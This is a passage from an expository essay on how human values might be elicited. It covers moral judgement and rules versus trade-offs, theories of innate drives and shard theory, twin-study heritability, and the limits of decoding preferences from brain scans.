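The person in the table would pull the lever but not push the man, unless pushing would save far more people. A strict rule would give the same answer for 5 lives and for 500. Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon found that a demanding memory task made people less willing to sacrifice one person to save five, but not less willing to sacrifice one to save 500. So large numbers seem to matter, although Quinlan and Cohen cite another reading of the same data, that numbers mattered only when people were under pressure.

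Cushman and colleagues (2012) found better evidence for the learned dislike itself. They asked people to perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter's face. Participants knew the acts were harmless, yet their blood vessels constricted more when they performed them than when they watched someone else do so or made similar movements with no violent meaning. A forecast of consequences can't explain this reaction, since there was no harm to forecast. Quinlan and Cohen object that Cushman's theory doesn't specify when each system is active or how their outputs combine. The theory also doesn't settle whether both systems use one scale. As with planning and habit, the brain could blend two tendencies to act without comparing lives and dislikes in the same units.

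John Mikhail explains the same judgements by rules. He proposes that people have an unconscious moral grammar, similar to the grammar that lets them recognise a sentence they have never heard. They first work out from a description who did what, what it caused and what the person intended. They then apply principles, including a ban on intentional harm and an exception for harm that is only a side effect of doing enough good. Pushing the man uses his body to stop the train, so it falls under the ban. The death of the workman on the siding is a side effect, so diverting the train may be permissible.

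The 2007 online survey tested this principle with a siding that loops back to the main track. In one version, a large man on the loop stops the train, so his death is the means of saving the five. In the other, a heavy object stops the train and a man happens to be standing in front of it. The lever and the number of deaths are the same, but 56 per cent approved in the first version and 72 per cent in the second. People seem to distinguish means from side effects, but this 16-point difference is much smaller than the 73-point difference between the lever and bridge cases, so other features must contribute. Greene and colleagues found in 2009 that roughly twice as many people approved of using a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor as approved of pushing him. The learned-value account predicts this effect of physical force, while a grammar more easily explains the distinction between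 means and side effects.

Cass Sunstein (2005) argued that many moral rules are heuristics, which usually work but lead to mistakes in unusual cases. In one of his examples, people choose between two airbags. With the first, a driver in a serious crash has a 2 per cent chance of dying. With the second, the chance is 1 per cent, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the airbag itself will kill the driver. Most people choose the first, although it carries almost twice the risk of death. Sunstein suggested that people punish betrayal by products meant to protect them, just as they would punish a disloyal friend.

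Gerd Gigerenzer, who helped develop the priority heuristic, takes a more favourable view of simple rules. He argues that nobody can calculate the best consequences in most real situations, so it makes little sense to call a simple rule a failed attempt to do so. He also stresses how much behaviour depends on the setting. In figures published in 2003, about 12 per cent of Germans, who had to opt in, were registered as organ donors, compared with more than 99 per cent of Austrians, who had to opt out. If people in both countries follow the rule "stick with the default", registration is almost no evidence of how much they value saving a stranger's life.

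If Sunstein is right, people who prefer the deadlier airbag would probably endorse a correction, and an elicitor should look for the aim behind the rule. On Gigerenzer's view, there may be no separate ranking of outcomes behind the rule to find.

Sydney Levine, Nick Chater and colleagues propose that moral judgement approximates a bargain, in which an act is acceptable if everyone it affects would have agreed to it. Negotiating every case would take too long, so people usually rely on rules that stand in for past agreements, and imagine the negotiation only when a rule seems to give the wrong answer. For example, most people accept that they shouldn't cut down a neighbour's tree without asking. But if a film company offered $100,000 for the tree that afternoon, and the neighbour couldn't be reached but would receive most of the money, many would expect the neighbour to agree. Levine and colleagues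 report that judgements about breaking rules sometimes follow such imagined bargains, in ways that neither fixed rules nor a simple total of benefits can explain.

Bargaining needs quantities, because each person must prefer the deal to no deal. People can use their own scales, since the tree's owner and the film company can each compare the tree with the money without anyone comparing the owner's happiness with the company's. Where the bargaining account is right, an elicitor would need to know both what a person wants and what they think others would accept.

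### Measuring inside the rules

People's moral judgements change gradually with the number of lives at stake, the chance of saving them, the amount of pain and the money on offer. Researchers can fit these judgements with exchange rates that differ from person to person, and some of the brain activity resembles that seen in ordinary choices. The clearest evidence for rules is that people refuse to consider some trades at all and judge acts with equal outcomes differently. People still set aside many of these rules when the stakes are large enough, which a heavy weight against the act could explain. Their outrage at being offered money for a sacred value is harder to explain with any fixed weight.

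Anyone eliciting a person's values would therefore have to find out which trades that person regards as legitimate before measuring a price. Someone who accepts a few pence per shock in the laboratory has shown how they value pain when an experimenter has already made the trade acceptable. We could not work out what they think a government should pay to prevent torture by multiplying that price by a million.

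## Do complex values grow from simple innate drives?

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. As Chen and Macosko (2026) point out in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, all of its strategies grew out of that rule. The rule fits in a sentence, but nobody could write out everything the program learned. Human values might also be too numerous and too dependent on circumstances to list, yet grow out of a much shorter list of innate drives, which are motivations that an animal doesn't have to learn, such as hunger. If so, researchers might be able to describe the drives even if adult values are too untidy to describe.

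### Hunger, thirst and company

The best-understood drives keep the body alive. Circuits in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord, respond when an animal runs short of food, water or air. Chen and Macosko cite rodent experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, air hunger, itch or nausea. In 2015, Nicholas Betley and colleagues found that such cells can also drive learning. They switched on hunger neurons in well-fed mice, and the mice learned to avoid flavours and places they had encountered while the neurons were active.

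Some social drives have similar circuits. In the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes research from Catherine Dulac's laboratory on neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mice are reunited. The evidence in people comes from a few patients with electrodes deep in the brain. Chen and Macosko mention cases in which stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases don't show that either region contains a drive for generosity, since the current may have worked by changing activity elsewhere.

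Many bodily drives work around a set point, as a thermostat does. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) built a reward function on this idea, in which an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to its set points. With squared distances, it looks like this:

drive = sum over all needs of (set point − current level)²

reward = drive before the outcome − drive after it

Suppose that an animal's set point for water is 10 units, that it now has 4, and that each drink adds 2. If its other needs stay the same, four drinks in a row have these effects:

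| | Water before | Water after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drink | 4 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Second drink | 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Third drink | 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fourth drink | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The drinks are identical, but the first is worth five times as much as the third, and the fourth is unpleasant. Satiety produced this pattern in monkeys' choices and in the activity of their orbitofrontal neurons. The rule that generates these values never changes, so someone who knew the set point and the current level could predict the value of every drink.

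An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) shows how quickly a change in the body can change what an animal wants. Rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water in the mouth, and they kept away from the lever. The researchers then injected the rats to make them crave salt for the first time in their lives. The rats went straight to the lever and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt in their new state. If they had relied on a value stored from past experience, they would have stayed away.

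Even for the simplest drives, however, what the brain rewards can differ from what the body needs. Thirst neurons in mice quieten within about a minute of drinking, long before much of the water has reached the blood. The reward therefore depends on a prediction from cues such as taste and swallowing, and these cues can mislead. Rats, for example, will work for saccharin, which is sweet but contains no calories.

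### Distance from a goal

Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield (2019) asked where value comes from. In a reinforcement-learning program, the programmer decides what counts as reward. Nobody does that for an animal in the wild, so its brain has to turn what the world supplies, such as juice, into reward. They proposed that animals track both their current state and the state they want to reach, on several dimensions at once, and that an outcome has value if it reduces the distance between the two.

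This extends the set-point idea from bodily needs to goals of any kind. A tenant who needs £900 for the rent and has £850 will value the next £50 highly. If the rent is her only goal, the £50 after that is worth nothing to her. An observer who didn't know about the rent would find it very strange that she values the two sums so differently.

In a separate study that year, Juechems, Summerfield and colleagues scanned people as they collected two kinds of asset. Payment depended on whichever asset a person had less of, so someone with eight of one and three of the other would gain a lot from five more of the second but nothing from five more of the first. Activity in the vmPFC tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance, not the total amount the person received. So a brain signal that seems to represent an option's worth can measure progress towards a goal, and someone using it to elicit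 values would have to know the goal to interpret it.

The account explains how a goal gives value to other things, but it doesn't fully explain where the goal came from. Evolution could supply a set point for the body's water level, but not for a goal like paying this month's rent.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Several researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed how innate drives could give rise to human values. Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which he estimates makes up over 90 per cent of the brain, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of mostly fixed circuits shaped by evolution. It triggers innate reactions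 and sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. In Byrnes's deliberately oversimplified example, a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts, so similar learning algorithms produce very different animals.

Chen and Macosko support this division with a count of cell types. Recent atlases of the mouse brain identified thousands of kinds of neuron, with the greatest variety in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum contain far more neurons. Chen and Macosko argue that the learning regions grow by repeating a few standard components, while innate circuits need specialized cells for each job. The count suggests that genes specify more detail in the deep regions. But many of those cells probably run the body and have little to do with reward, as in one of the paper's own examples, swallowing, which requires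 coordinating dozens of muscles. Their interpretation is also not independent support for Byrnes, since they credit him with inspiring it and helping with the writing, and the paper has not yet passed peer review.

The hardest problem for Byrnes's account is how fixed circuits can respond to learned ideas. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, and part of that feeling would come from the Steering Subsystem. Yet no innate circuit could contain the concept "scientist", and the neurons that represent it differ from person to person. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes treats linking a learned concept to the right innate reaction as a symbol grounding problem.

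His answer relies on circuits he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem. In one of his examples, an innate circuit makes a baby laugh when there are mild signs of danger but the baby is otherwise safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A Thought Assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning part of the brain and learns to predict when the baby will laugh. Connections that help the prediction grow stronger, and the rest fade. As the child learns about embarrassment, status and other subtler threats, the predictor comes to respond to thoughts about them too, so that eventually a joke about a tax inspector can trigger a reaction that evolved for play-fighting.

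Songbirds show that brains can produce rewards of this indirect kind. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Marblestone describes how its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, and how these error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. The bird rewards itself by comparing its singing with a song it has learned. This shows that an innate system can use a learned standard, but not that it does so through Thought Assessors. Marblestone accepts that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated.

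Marblestone argues that neuroscience has neglected the brain's training signals. AI researchers build a learning system from an architecture, a learning rule and a training signal that defines success. He thinks they have largely mastered the first two but know little about which training signals evolution produced. In 2016 he proposed that evolution gave different parts of the cortex many specialised training signals. There is some evidence for this in fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. Byrnes expects the human brain to have hundreds or thousands of signals, each with its own Thought Assessor. Marblestone thinks finding them would take very large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

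### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes's later work tries to specify particular social drives. In an earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he writes that the ideal specification would be something like readable computer code that fits everyday behaviour, makes evolutionary sense and could run on real neurons. The rule for sympathy is roughly that when you think about someone you regard as a friend, signs of their pleasure are rewarding and signs of their pain are unpleasant, with the effects reversed for an enemy.

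Even a rule this short can produce opposite values. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes links what he calls Sympathy Reward to both compassion and dehumanisation. If a beggar's suffering is unpleasant to think about, a passer-by can end the feeling by helping, by crossing the road, or by coming to think of beggars as less than fully human.

Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to believe that others think well of you, has the same feature to a greater degree. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and have passed norms from person to person. A child who enjoys approval may therefore grow up devout or sceptical, depending on what the people around them approve of.

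A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that approval can keep a norm going but can't start one. People punish harmless offences such as unfashionable clothes, and the reader argued that whoever did so first must have had another motive. Byrnes proposed in reply that social patterns begin for non-social reasons and then become self-sustaining. That may well be right, but it means the content of a norm can depend on historical accidents that no description of the drive would include.

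### What reward leaves behind

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner drew heavily on Byrnes's picture of the brain when they developed shard theory in 2022. Byrnes concentrates on the source of reward, but shard theory is mainly about what the brain learns from it. In their theory, human values are "contextually activated heuristics" shaped by crude, genetically specified reward circuits. They call each of these influences on decisions a shard.

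*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses friendship as an example. Seeing a friend smile activates a person's reward circuits, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke. After enough repetitions, the person has a friendship shard that favours spending time with the friend whenever the friend is nearby. When several shards are active at once, each makes the person more or less likely to choose each plan under consideration.

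In shard theory, a fairly simple process generates values that fit the heuristics view. A person might be generous to a friend in the room but not to a stranger described on a form, without any underlying ranking that reconciles the two responses. The theory still needs some common scale, though. If shards bid for plans, the brain must be able to weigh the strengths of their bids against one another, even if those strengths change with the context.

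Shard theory also distinguishes a person's values from the reward that shaped them. A contributor to the forum discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* uses this to explain why most people wouldn't want a machine to stimulate their reward circuits directly. The friendship shard steers a person toward time with the friend, not toward the reward that once followed it, and so steers them away from a life attached to the machine. If this is right, giving people as much of the reward signal as possible would work against their values.

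Pope and Turner use "values" broadly, to mean what Byrnes would call desires. Byrnes likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and could list 5,000 more things. He points out that there can't be a separate gene for each. Genes that affect taste help to explain why he likes the chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty help to explain why he likes the river, but he would like the river a little more if he had had his first kiss beside it. He guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, and that describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

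These numbers are guesses, but they help show what "simple" can mean here. Pope and Turner call the reward circuits crude. Byrnes calls them intricate, and Chen and Macosko compare them to tax software, in which programmers have to write out every special case. A generator of that kind would be short compared with adult values but full of special cases, unlike AlphaZero's reward of plus one for a win and minus one for a loss.

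### Values from language

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, gives the drives a smaller role. He thinks human values are mainly concepts such as "fair" or "loyal", which people learn largely from language and culture. In his account, the cortex learns these concepts as it learns others, by finding patterns that help it predict what people will say and do. He warns that the account is speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details.

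In his account, drives dominate when people are hungry or in danger. Once those needs are met, strong innate rewards become rare, so people decide what to do by asking what they *should* do, and they answer from what they have learned about how people like them behave. The cortex can also influence the reward system, so that acting on a concept such as honesty becomes rewarding in itself. Values acquired in this way can guide a person without much help from the original drives.

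Good and bad feelings also spread between concepts that often occur together. Someone who approves of one policy and often hears it praised alongside a second will tend to approve of the second, even if the two are logically unrelated. Millidge uses this to explain why people's opinions on unrelated political questions often correlate. He concludes that philosophers won't find a consistent system underneath our moral concepts, any more than linguists will find a formal grammar that accounts for every quirk of a language.

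If Millidge is right, an elicitor would learn more about most people's values from human writing than from a map of the hypothalamus. He similarly expects AI systems that learn from human writing to acquire human-like concepts of value, although getting them to act on those concepts is a further problem. But a person can understand a concept without caring about it. Byrnes's example is the high-functioning sociopath, who can correctly answer questions about honour and justice but isn't motivated by either. Learning from language can explain how people acquire the concept of justice, but some drive, perhaps sympathy or a desire for approval, still seems necessary to explain why most of them care about it.

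### The argument from twins

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so a simple estimate is:

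heritability = 2 × (similarity of identical twins − similarity of non-identical twins)

If scores for conservatism correlate at 0.50 in identical twins and 0.30 in non-identical twins (invented figures), the heritability is 0.40. The remaining 0.10 of the identical twins' similarity would come from their shared upbringing. Half of the variation in scores would come from experiences the twins didn't share and from measurement error.

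Miller reports a heritability of about 40 per cent for political values, and cites studies that found genetic influences on religious belief, moral intuitions, tastes in food and attitudes to financial risk. A 2015 meta-analysis of some 17,800 human traits found an average heritability of 49 per cent, and shared upbringing usually made little difference. Heritability also rises with age for some traits, such as intelligence, where it goes from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Miller argues that if genes only set up a few crude drives and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up.

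Byrnes finds the rise unsurprising. He imagines Alice, whose innate rewards would make her sympathetic to authoritarian politics but who isn't exposed to it during her sheltered childhood. As an adult she reads and travels more, and eventually comes across arguments for it that appeal to her. Two people with similar drives will tend to end up living similar lives, but it takes them time to discover what suits them. The drives also change, most obviously at puberty. Pope added that he had always expected genes to explain about half of the variation in values, and that shard theory concerns how they do it.

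These replies are convincing as far as they go, because we can't infer a mechanism from a heritability figure. Skill at basketball is heritable, probably in large part because height is. Twin studies also usually compare people within one culture, so they can miss even a very large cultural effect if everyone in the study shares it. For example, a society could become far more tolerant in 50 years while the heritability of tolerance stayed at 40 per cent.

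The figures are uncertain because estimates from measured DNA are often lower than those from twins. *Missing Heritability* gives two possible explanations. The DNA studies may miss rare genetic variants, or the twin studies may mistake some effects of environment for effects of genes. For adult personality, *Heritability* attributes most of the gap to genes whose effects depend on which other genes a person has. That would fit a theory in which several drives interact, but it would also make it very hard to trace a value to particular genes.

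Miller's evidence rules out the idea that all humans have the same innate rewards. If those rewards differ enough to affect people's politics, researchers can't describe one human reward function and apply it to everybody.

### How blank is the cortex?

Miller also disputes the claim that the cortex starts out as a general learner. Brain-imaging studies have found that genes influence the wiring and structure of the whole cortex, and he has never met a neuroscientist who thinks it starts out random. Byrnes replies that the randomness is only local. Genes lay down the large-scale connections, which bias each area towards learning particular kinds of patterns, but the fine connections within an area depend on experience.

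Experiments on ferrets favour Byrnes on this point. Mriganka Sur's laboratory redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The area developed cells that responded to the orientation of lines, much as visual cortex does. So the input largely determined what the area learned, although its circuits still differed from those of visual cortex.

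Defenders of shard theory also point out that the human genome has about three billion base pairs, while the brain has around 100 trillion synapses, so genes couldn't list every connection. But the brain could still have a great deal of innate structure, because a short program can produce a very complicated result.

The sharpest exchange was about the fear of death. Pope and Turner argue that genes can't simply wire the thought of death to a fear circuit, because the concept forms in different neurons in different people and small children don't have it. Miller replied that, by the same reasoning, genes couldn't build a spine or a retina, and that animals have clearly evolved ways of avoiding death, such as the extra eyes that help jumping spiders notice predators behind them. But these examples don't answer Pope and Turner, who accept that evolution can make animals avoid danger and ask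 how it does so. A spider's eyes, a startle reflex and a fear of heights all help keep an animal alive without a circuit for the idea of death. Adults who plan for their death, for example by making a will, combine such reactions with a concept they learned from other people.

Miller's point about the cortex still matters for describing the generator. If genes affect how fast people learn, how curious they are and which patterns they notice most easily, then these traits also help determine what people come to value, and even a complete list of drives would omit them.

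### One set of drives, many lives

The contributor who wrote about reward machines argues that even two people with identical reward circuits would end up with different values, because different strategies would have brought them reward. Suppose two sisters have the same strong desire for approval. One gets it from singing in a choir and the other from working on a trading floor, and at 40 they disagree about money, religion and how to spend a Sunday. Different drives can also lead people to the same choice. One man gives up meat out of sympathy for animals, another because meat disgusts him, and a third because his friends have stopped eating it. All three would give the same answer in a survey, and no one could tell from that answer which drive was responsible.

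To predict a person's values from their drives, a researcher would need at least three things:

innate drives + the way the brain learns + everything the person has experienced → adult values

Nobody has a complete account of the first two, and the third is unavailable for anyone older than a newborn. Small differences in experience could also have large effects, since early habits influence which experiences a person has later.

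Knowledge of the drives would still show an elicitor which answers are likely to change after a meal, a night's sleep or a month alone. It could reveal that one person feels disapproval much more intensely than another, and so may be more inclined to give the answer an interviewer wants. It might also help predict how someone would react to a situation they had never faced, as the rats' need for salt predicted their interest in the lever better than their past experience did.

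Measuring people's innate drives wouldn't show which ones they endorse. Chen and Macosko note that humans have innate drives to eat calorie-dense food and seek social approval, and that processed sugar and social media now exploit them. A researcher could precisely measure the drive for sugar in a man who is trying to give it up, but he wouldn't consider sugar one of his values.

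## How well can preferences be read from brain activity?

If brain activity shows what people want, a scan could reveal the preferences of someone who can't answer questions or has a reason to lie. Researchers have tested this mainly with brain imaging and choices among everyday goods. They train a statistical model, or decoder, on some of the scans and choices, then check how often it predicts the remaining choices from the remaining scans. Guessing between two items is right half the time, so a decoder with 60 per cent accuracy is a fifth of the way from chance to perfect accuracy.

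### Scans of people who were only looking

A scan taken during a choice may reflect the act of choosing as well as the value of the options. In 2009, Maël Lebreton and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people in the scanner to judge the age of faces, houses and paintings. Activity in the vmPFC and several connected areas still varied with how pleasant each person found the pictures. Scans can therefore contain information about preferences even when people are thinking about something else.

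*Choice from Non-Choice* (Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2011) tested whether such activity predicts particular choices. It measured activity in the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the vmPFC, while people looked at goods without choosing. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) later reanalysed the data and gave further details. Twelve people saw each of 20 consumer items 11 times over about an hour. They then chose between every possible pair of items twice outside the scanner, making 380 choices each.

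Levy and colleagues ranked each person's items by brain activity and predicted that the person would choose the higher-ranked item in each pair. They were right 56 per cent of the time overall, and 83 per cent for the items furthest apart in the ranking. People chose differently the second time on 9.3 per cent of repeated pairs, so a method that makes the same prediction both times could have been right on at most about 95 per cent of choices. Inconsistent choices therefore explain little of the gap between 56 per cent and perfect accuracy.

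Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, wanted to infer what people would choose when no choice data exist. They scanned people while they looked at snack foods. They then used a statistical method to search the whole brain for the small blocks of tissue that best predicted choices, with a penalty for using too many, instead of averaging activity within regions chosen in advance. Webb and colleagues think this more sophisticated use of the scans explains the higher accuracy, about 61 per cent on choices the model had not seen.

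*Appearance Matters* (Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues, 2012) reported similar accuracy for packaged foods. Anita Tusche and colleagues (2010) achieved higher accuracy with pictures of cars, even for participants who were concentrating on another task when the cars appeared.

| Study | What people saw in the scanner | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | 20 consumer items | 56% | 50% |
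| Smith and colleagues | Snack foods | 61% | 50% |
| Van der Laan and colleagues | Packaged foods | up to 61.2% | 50% |
| Tusche and colleagues | Cars | about 75% | 50% |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Tusche and colleagues predicted whether a person would want to buy a single car, while Levy and colleagues predicted choices within pairs, and in many pairs the person liked both items about equally. "Up to 61.2 per cent" is also the best result from several brain regions, and the best of several noisy results tends to be partly due to luck.

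### Brain data against a price tag

Webb and colleagues asked how much of this modest accuracy was due to the brain and how much to the scanner. Their neural random utility model assumes that each item has a value in the brain that varies from moment to moment, and that more noise enters when the person compares two items. The chance of choosing item *i* over item *j* is then:

chance of choosing *i* = Φ[(average value of *i* − average value of *j*) ÷ noise]

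Φ turns the result into a probability, as it did for the monkeys' juice choices. The scanner adds another source of error:

measured activity = constant + γ × value + measurement error

A researcher who ignores measurement error will underestimate how strongly value affects choice, because differences in measured activity will often reflect only that error. Webb and colleagues could estimate the error because each person faced every pair twice. The choice could change the second time, but the measurement error for that pair stayed the same. They found that the measurement error was about 4.7 times as large as the noise in the brain and accounted for over 95 per cent of the variance in the model. They regard this as an upper limit, since their method tends to overestimate the error. Correcting for the error made the estimated effect of brain activity on choice about five times as large.

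More scanning would reduce only the part of the error that varies randomly from one viewing to the next. Even if all of the error were random, reducing it to the size of the brain's own noise would take about 22 (4.7²) times as many viewings, so each person would spend around 22 hours in the scanner to value 20 items. Some of the error probably comes from measuring the wrong patch of tissue, and more viewings would not reduce that part.

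Webb and colleagues also compared the scans with two facts about each item that anyone could look up, its price and its star rating on Amazon:

| Information used | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Ranking of items by brain activity | 55.7% |
| Neural random utility model | 57.9% or 60.3% |
| Price and star rating | 64.5% or 65.4% |
| Brain activity, price and star rating | 69.6% or 71.0% |

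Where the table gives two figures, they come from different ways of calculating accuracy. The figures are for choices that the researchers had used to fit the models, though the results held up when half of the choices were kept back for testing. Strangers' opinions of a product predicted a person's choices better than that person's own brain activity did. Adding the brain data still raised accuracy by about five percentage points, so the data contained information about the individual that prices and star ratings did not.

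The items included lottery tickets that offered an even chance of winning a prize between $10 and $30. People consistently chose the tickets with larger prizes, but even the corrected model predicted that a larger prize would raise demand by only about 10 per cent using activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, and about 20 per cent using activity in the striatum. Asking these people whether they preferred a chance of $30 to a chance of $10 would have predicted their choices much better.

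For eliciting preferences, the most important comparison is between scanning people's brains and asking them, and scans have added little to what people report. In 2007, Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned people as they decided whether to buy products. *Implicit IAT Measures and Neurophysiological fNIRS Markers in Response to High-Engagement Advertising* describes this influential experiment as showing that brain activity could predict purchases more accurately than ratings alone. But Dan Ariely and Gregory Berns pointed out in 2010 that adding the brain data to people's own ratings only raised the share of variation explained from 52.8 to 53.3 per cent.

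### Checking a person's word

A weak brain signal can be more useful when people have a reason to lie. A street light benefits everyone on the street, including those who didn't pay for it. The neighbours should install one if it is worth more to them in total than it costs, so they need to know what it is worth to each of them. If people who value the light more pay more, they will understate its value. If everyone pays the same, some may pay more than it is worth to them. Economists have proved that when only each person knows what the light is worth to them, no set of rules can always lead to the right decision, cover the cost and leave everyone willing to take part.

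In 2009, Ian Krajbich and colleagues used brain scans to get around this result in the laboratory. They privately told each participant how much an abstract public good was worth to him or her, and trained a classifier to recognise from a scan whether that value was high or low. According to Webb and colleagues, the classifier was right about 60 per cent of the time.

A simplified version with invented amounts shows how such a weak signal can make honesty pay. Suppose that the good is worth $30 to people with a high value and $10 to people with a low value:

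1. Each person reports a high or a low value.
2. The classifier makes its own guess from the person's scan.
3. If the reports justify providing the good, people who reported a high value pay $20 and people who reported a low value pay $5.
4. Each person also receives $40 if the classifier agrees with the report, and pays $60 if it disagrees.

The last step works like a bet, with these average results:

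honest report: 0.6 × $40 − 0.4 × $60 = $0

false report: 0.4 × $40 − 0.6 × $60 = −$20

A person with a high value who reports a low one saves $15 in tax but loses $20 on the bet, so honesty is better on average. An honest person gains $10 if their value is high ($30 − $20) and $5 if it is low ($10 − $5), so people with either value have a reason to take part. Honest people's bets average out to zero, so they don't unbalance the budget.

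The scheme works with any accuracy above chance, but a worse classifier requires larger bets. To keep the average penalty for lying at $20, the bet would have to change as follows:

| Accuracy of the classifier | Received if it agrees | Paid if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $90 | $110 |
| 60% | $40 | $60 |
| 90% | $2.50 | $22.50 |

At 60 per cent accuracy, a person who truthfully reports a low value accepts a 40 per cent chance of paying $60 for an average gain of $5, which many people would refuse. The scheme also depends on people believing that the classifier works and being unable to fool it, for instance by thinking about something else.

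Participants in the experiment nearly always reported their values truthfully. The scan added a reason to be honest that reports or choices alone could not have supplied, but the experimenters did not use it to discover anyone's preferences. They had assigned the values themselves, so they could train the classifier on correct answers. For a real street light, they would first need honest answers to train on, perhaps about other goods that people had no reason to lie about, and the classifier would then have to work for the light as well.

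### Forecasting a crowd from a few brains

Brain scans compare better with questions and choices for predicting what a whole market will do. In a 2017 study, Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson scanned 30 people as they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, predicted each person's own choices. But only activity in the nucleus accumbens, and not the participants' choices, forecast which projects would reach their funding goals online weeks later.

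Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, used data from two experiments to test whether forecasts of choices in internet markets depended on how well the scanned group represented each market. The accuracy of forecasts based on behaviour did depend on this, but forecasts based on brain activity remained statistically significant either way. They think early emotional responses may be more alike across people than the choices that follow.

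This explanation makes sense if a choice combines a first reaction that most people share with considerations that vary from person to person, such as income or age. Averaging over 30 people removes individual quirks, but not a bias they share because, for example, they are all students. A measure of the first reaction would avoid that bias. It would also leave out much of what distinguishes one person's values from another's, so it could forecast a market well without measuring any individual's values well.

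Forecasting studies also tend to cover few products. *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* recorded electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) while people watched videos of entrepreneurs asking for investment. The difference in activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain, averaged over each video, correlated at 0.66 with the amount the entrepreneur raised. The viewers' own predictions about whether the entrepreneur would get a deal correlated at 0.46. The reported significance levels imply a sample of only about 14 pitches, so the true correlation for the brain measure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. The study therefore can't establish that EEG forecasts better than asking viewers. The similarity between viewers' brain responses did not predict the amounts raised.

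### New people, new goods and new sessions

A useful decoder would have to work for people and goods it was not trained on. When Webb and colleagues fitted their model to each person separately, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was clearly and positively related to choice in six of the twelve people and not clearly related to it in the other six. The link between neural activity and blood flow varies between people for reasons unrelated to value, so the same blood-flow reading can reflect different levels of neural activity in different people. The fine patterns that many decoders rely on also differ from brain to brain.

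Daniel McNamee and colleagues (2013) trained decoders on the patterns of brain activity evoked by one kind of good and tested them on another. This worked in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, as a common currency would require. Lower down, in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, they found separate patterns for the value of food and the value of consumer items, so a decoder trained there on food would be little use for consumer items.

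Scans can also change from one session to the next. Maxwell Elliott and colleagues (2020) combined 90 experiments that had scanned people repeatedly on the same task. The average reliability was about 0.4, where 1 would mean that repeated scans gave identical measurements of the differences between people. At that reliability, a scan measure can't be expected to correlate above √0.4, or about 0.63, with even a perfectly measured trait. Philip Kragel and colleagues replied in 2021 that patterns across many small blocks of tissue can be much more reliable than the regional averages used in most of those experiments. However, most market forecasts also use regional averages.

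Researchers can draw different conclusions from the same brain scans. In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 research teams scans of 108 people who had accepted or rejected gambles with an even chance of winning or losing money. Each team analysed the data in its own way and reported whether the scans supported each of nine hypotheses. On average across the hypotheses, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

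One question was whether activity in the vmPFC rose with the amount a person could win, which is close to the central claim of the clean-representation view. Two groups of participants saw different ranges of gambles, and 37 per cent of teams answered yes for one group and 21 per cent for the other. Most teams' maps of brain activity were similar before the teams applied their significance cut-offs, so much of the disagreement came from how they defined the region and which cut-offs they chose.

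Prediction studies are partly protected from this problem, because a poor analysis usually predicts new choices poorly. The protection fails if researchers try many analyses and report the one that did best on the test data.

### Decoding a preference from a brain without values

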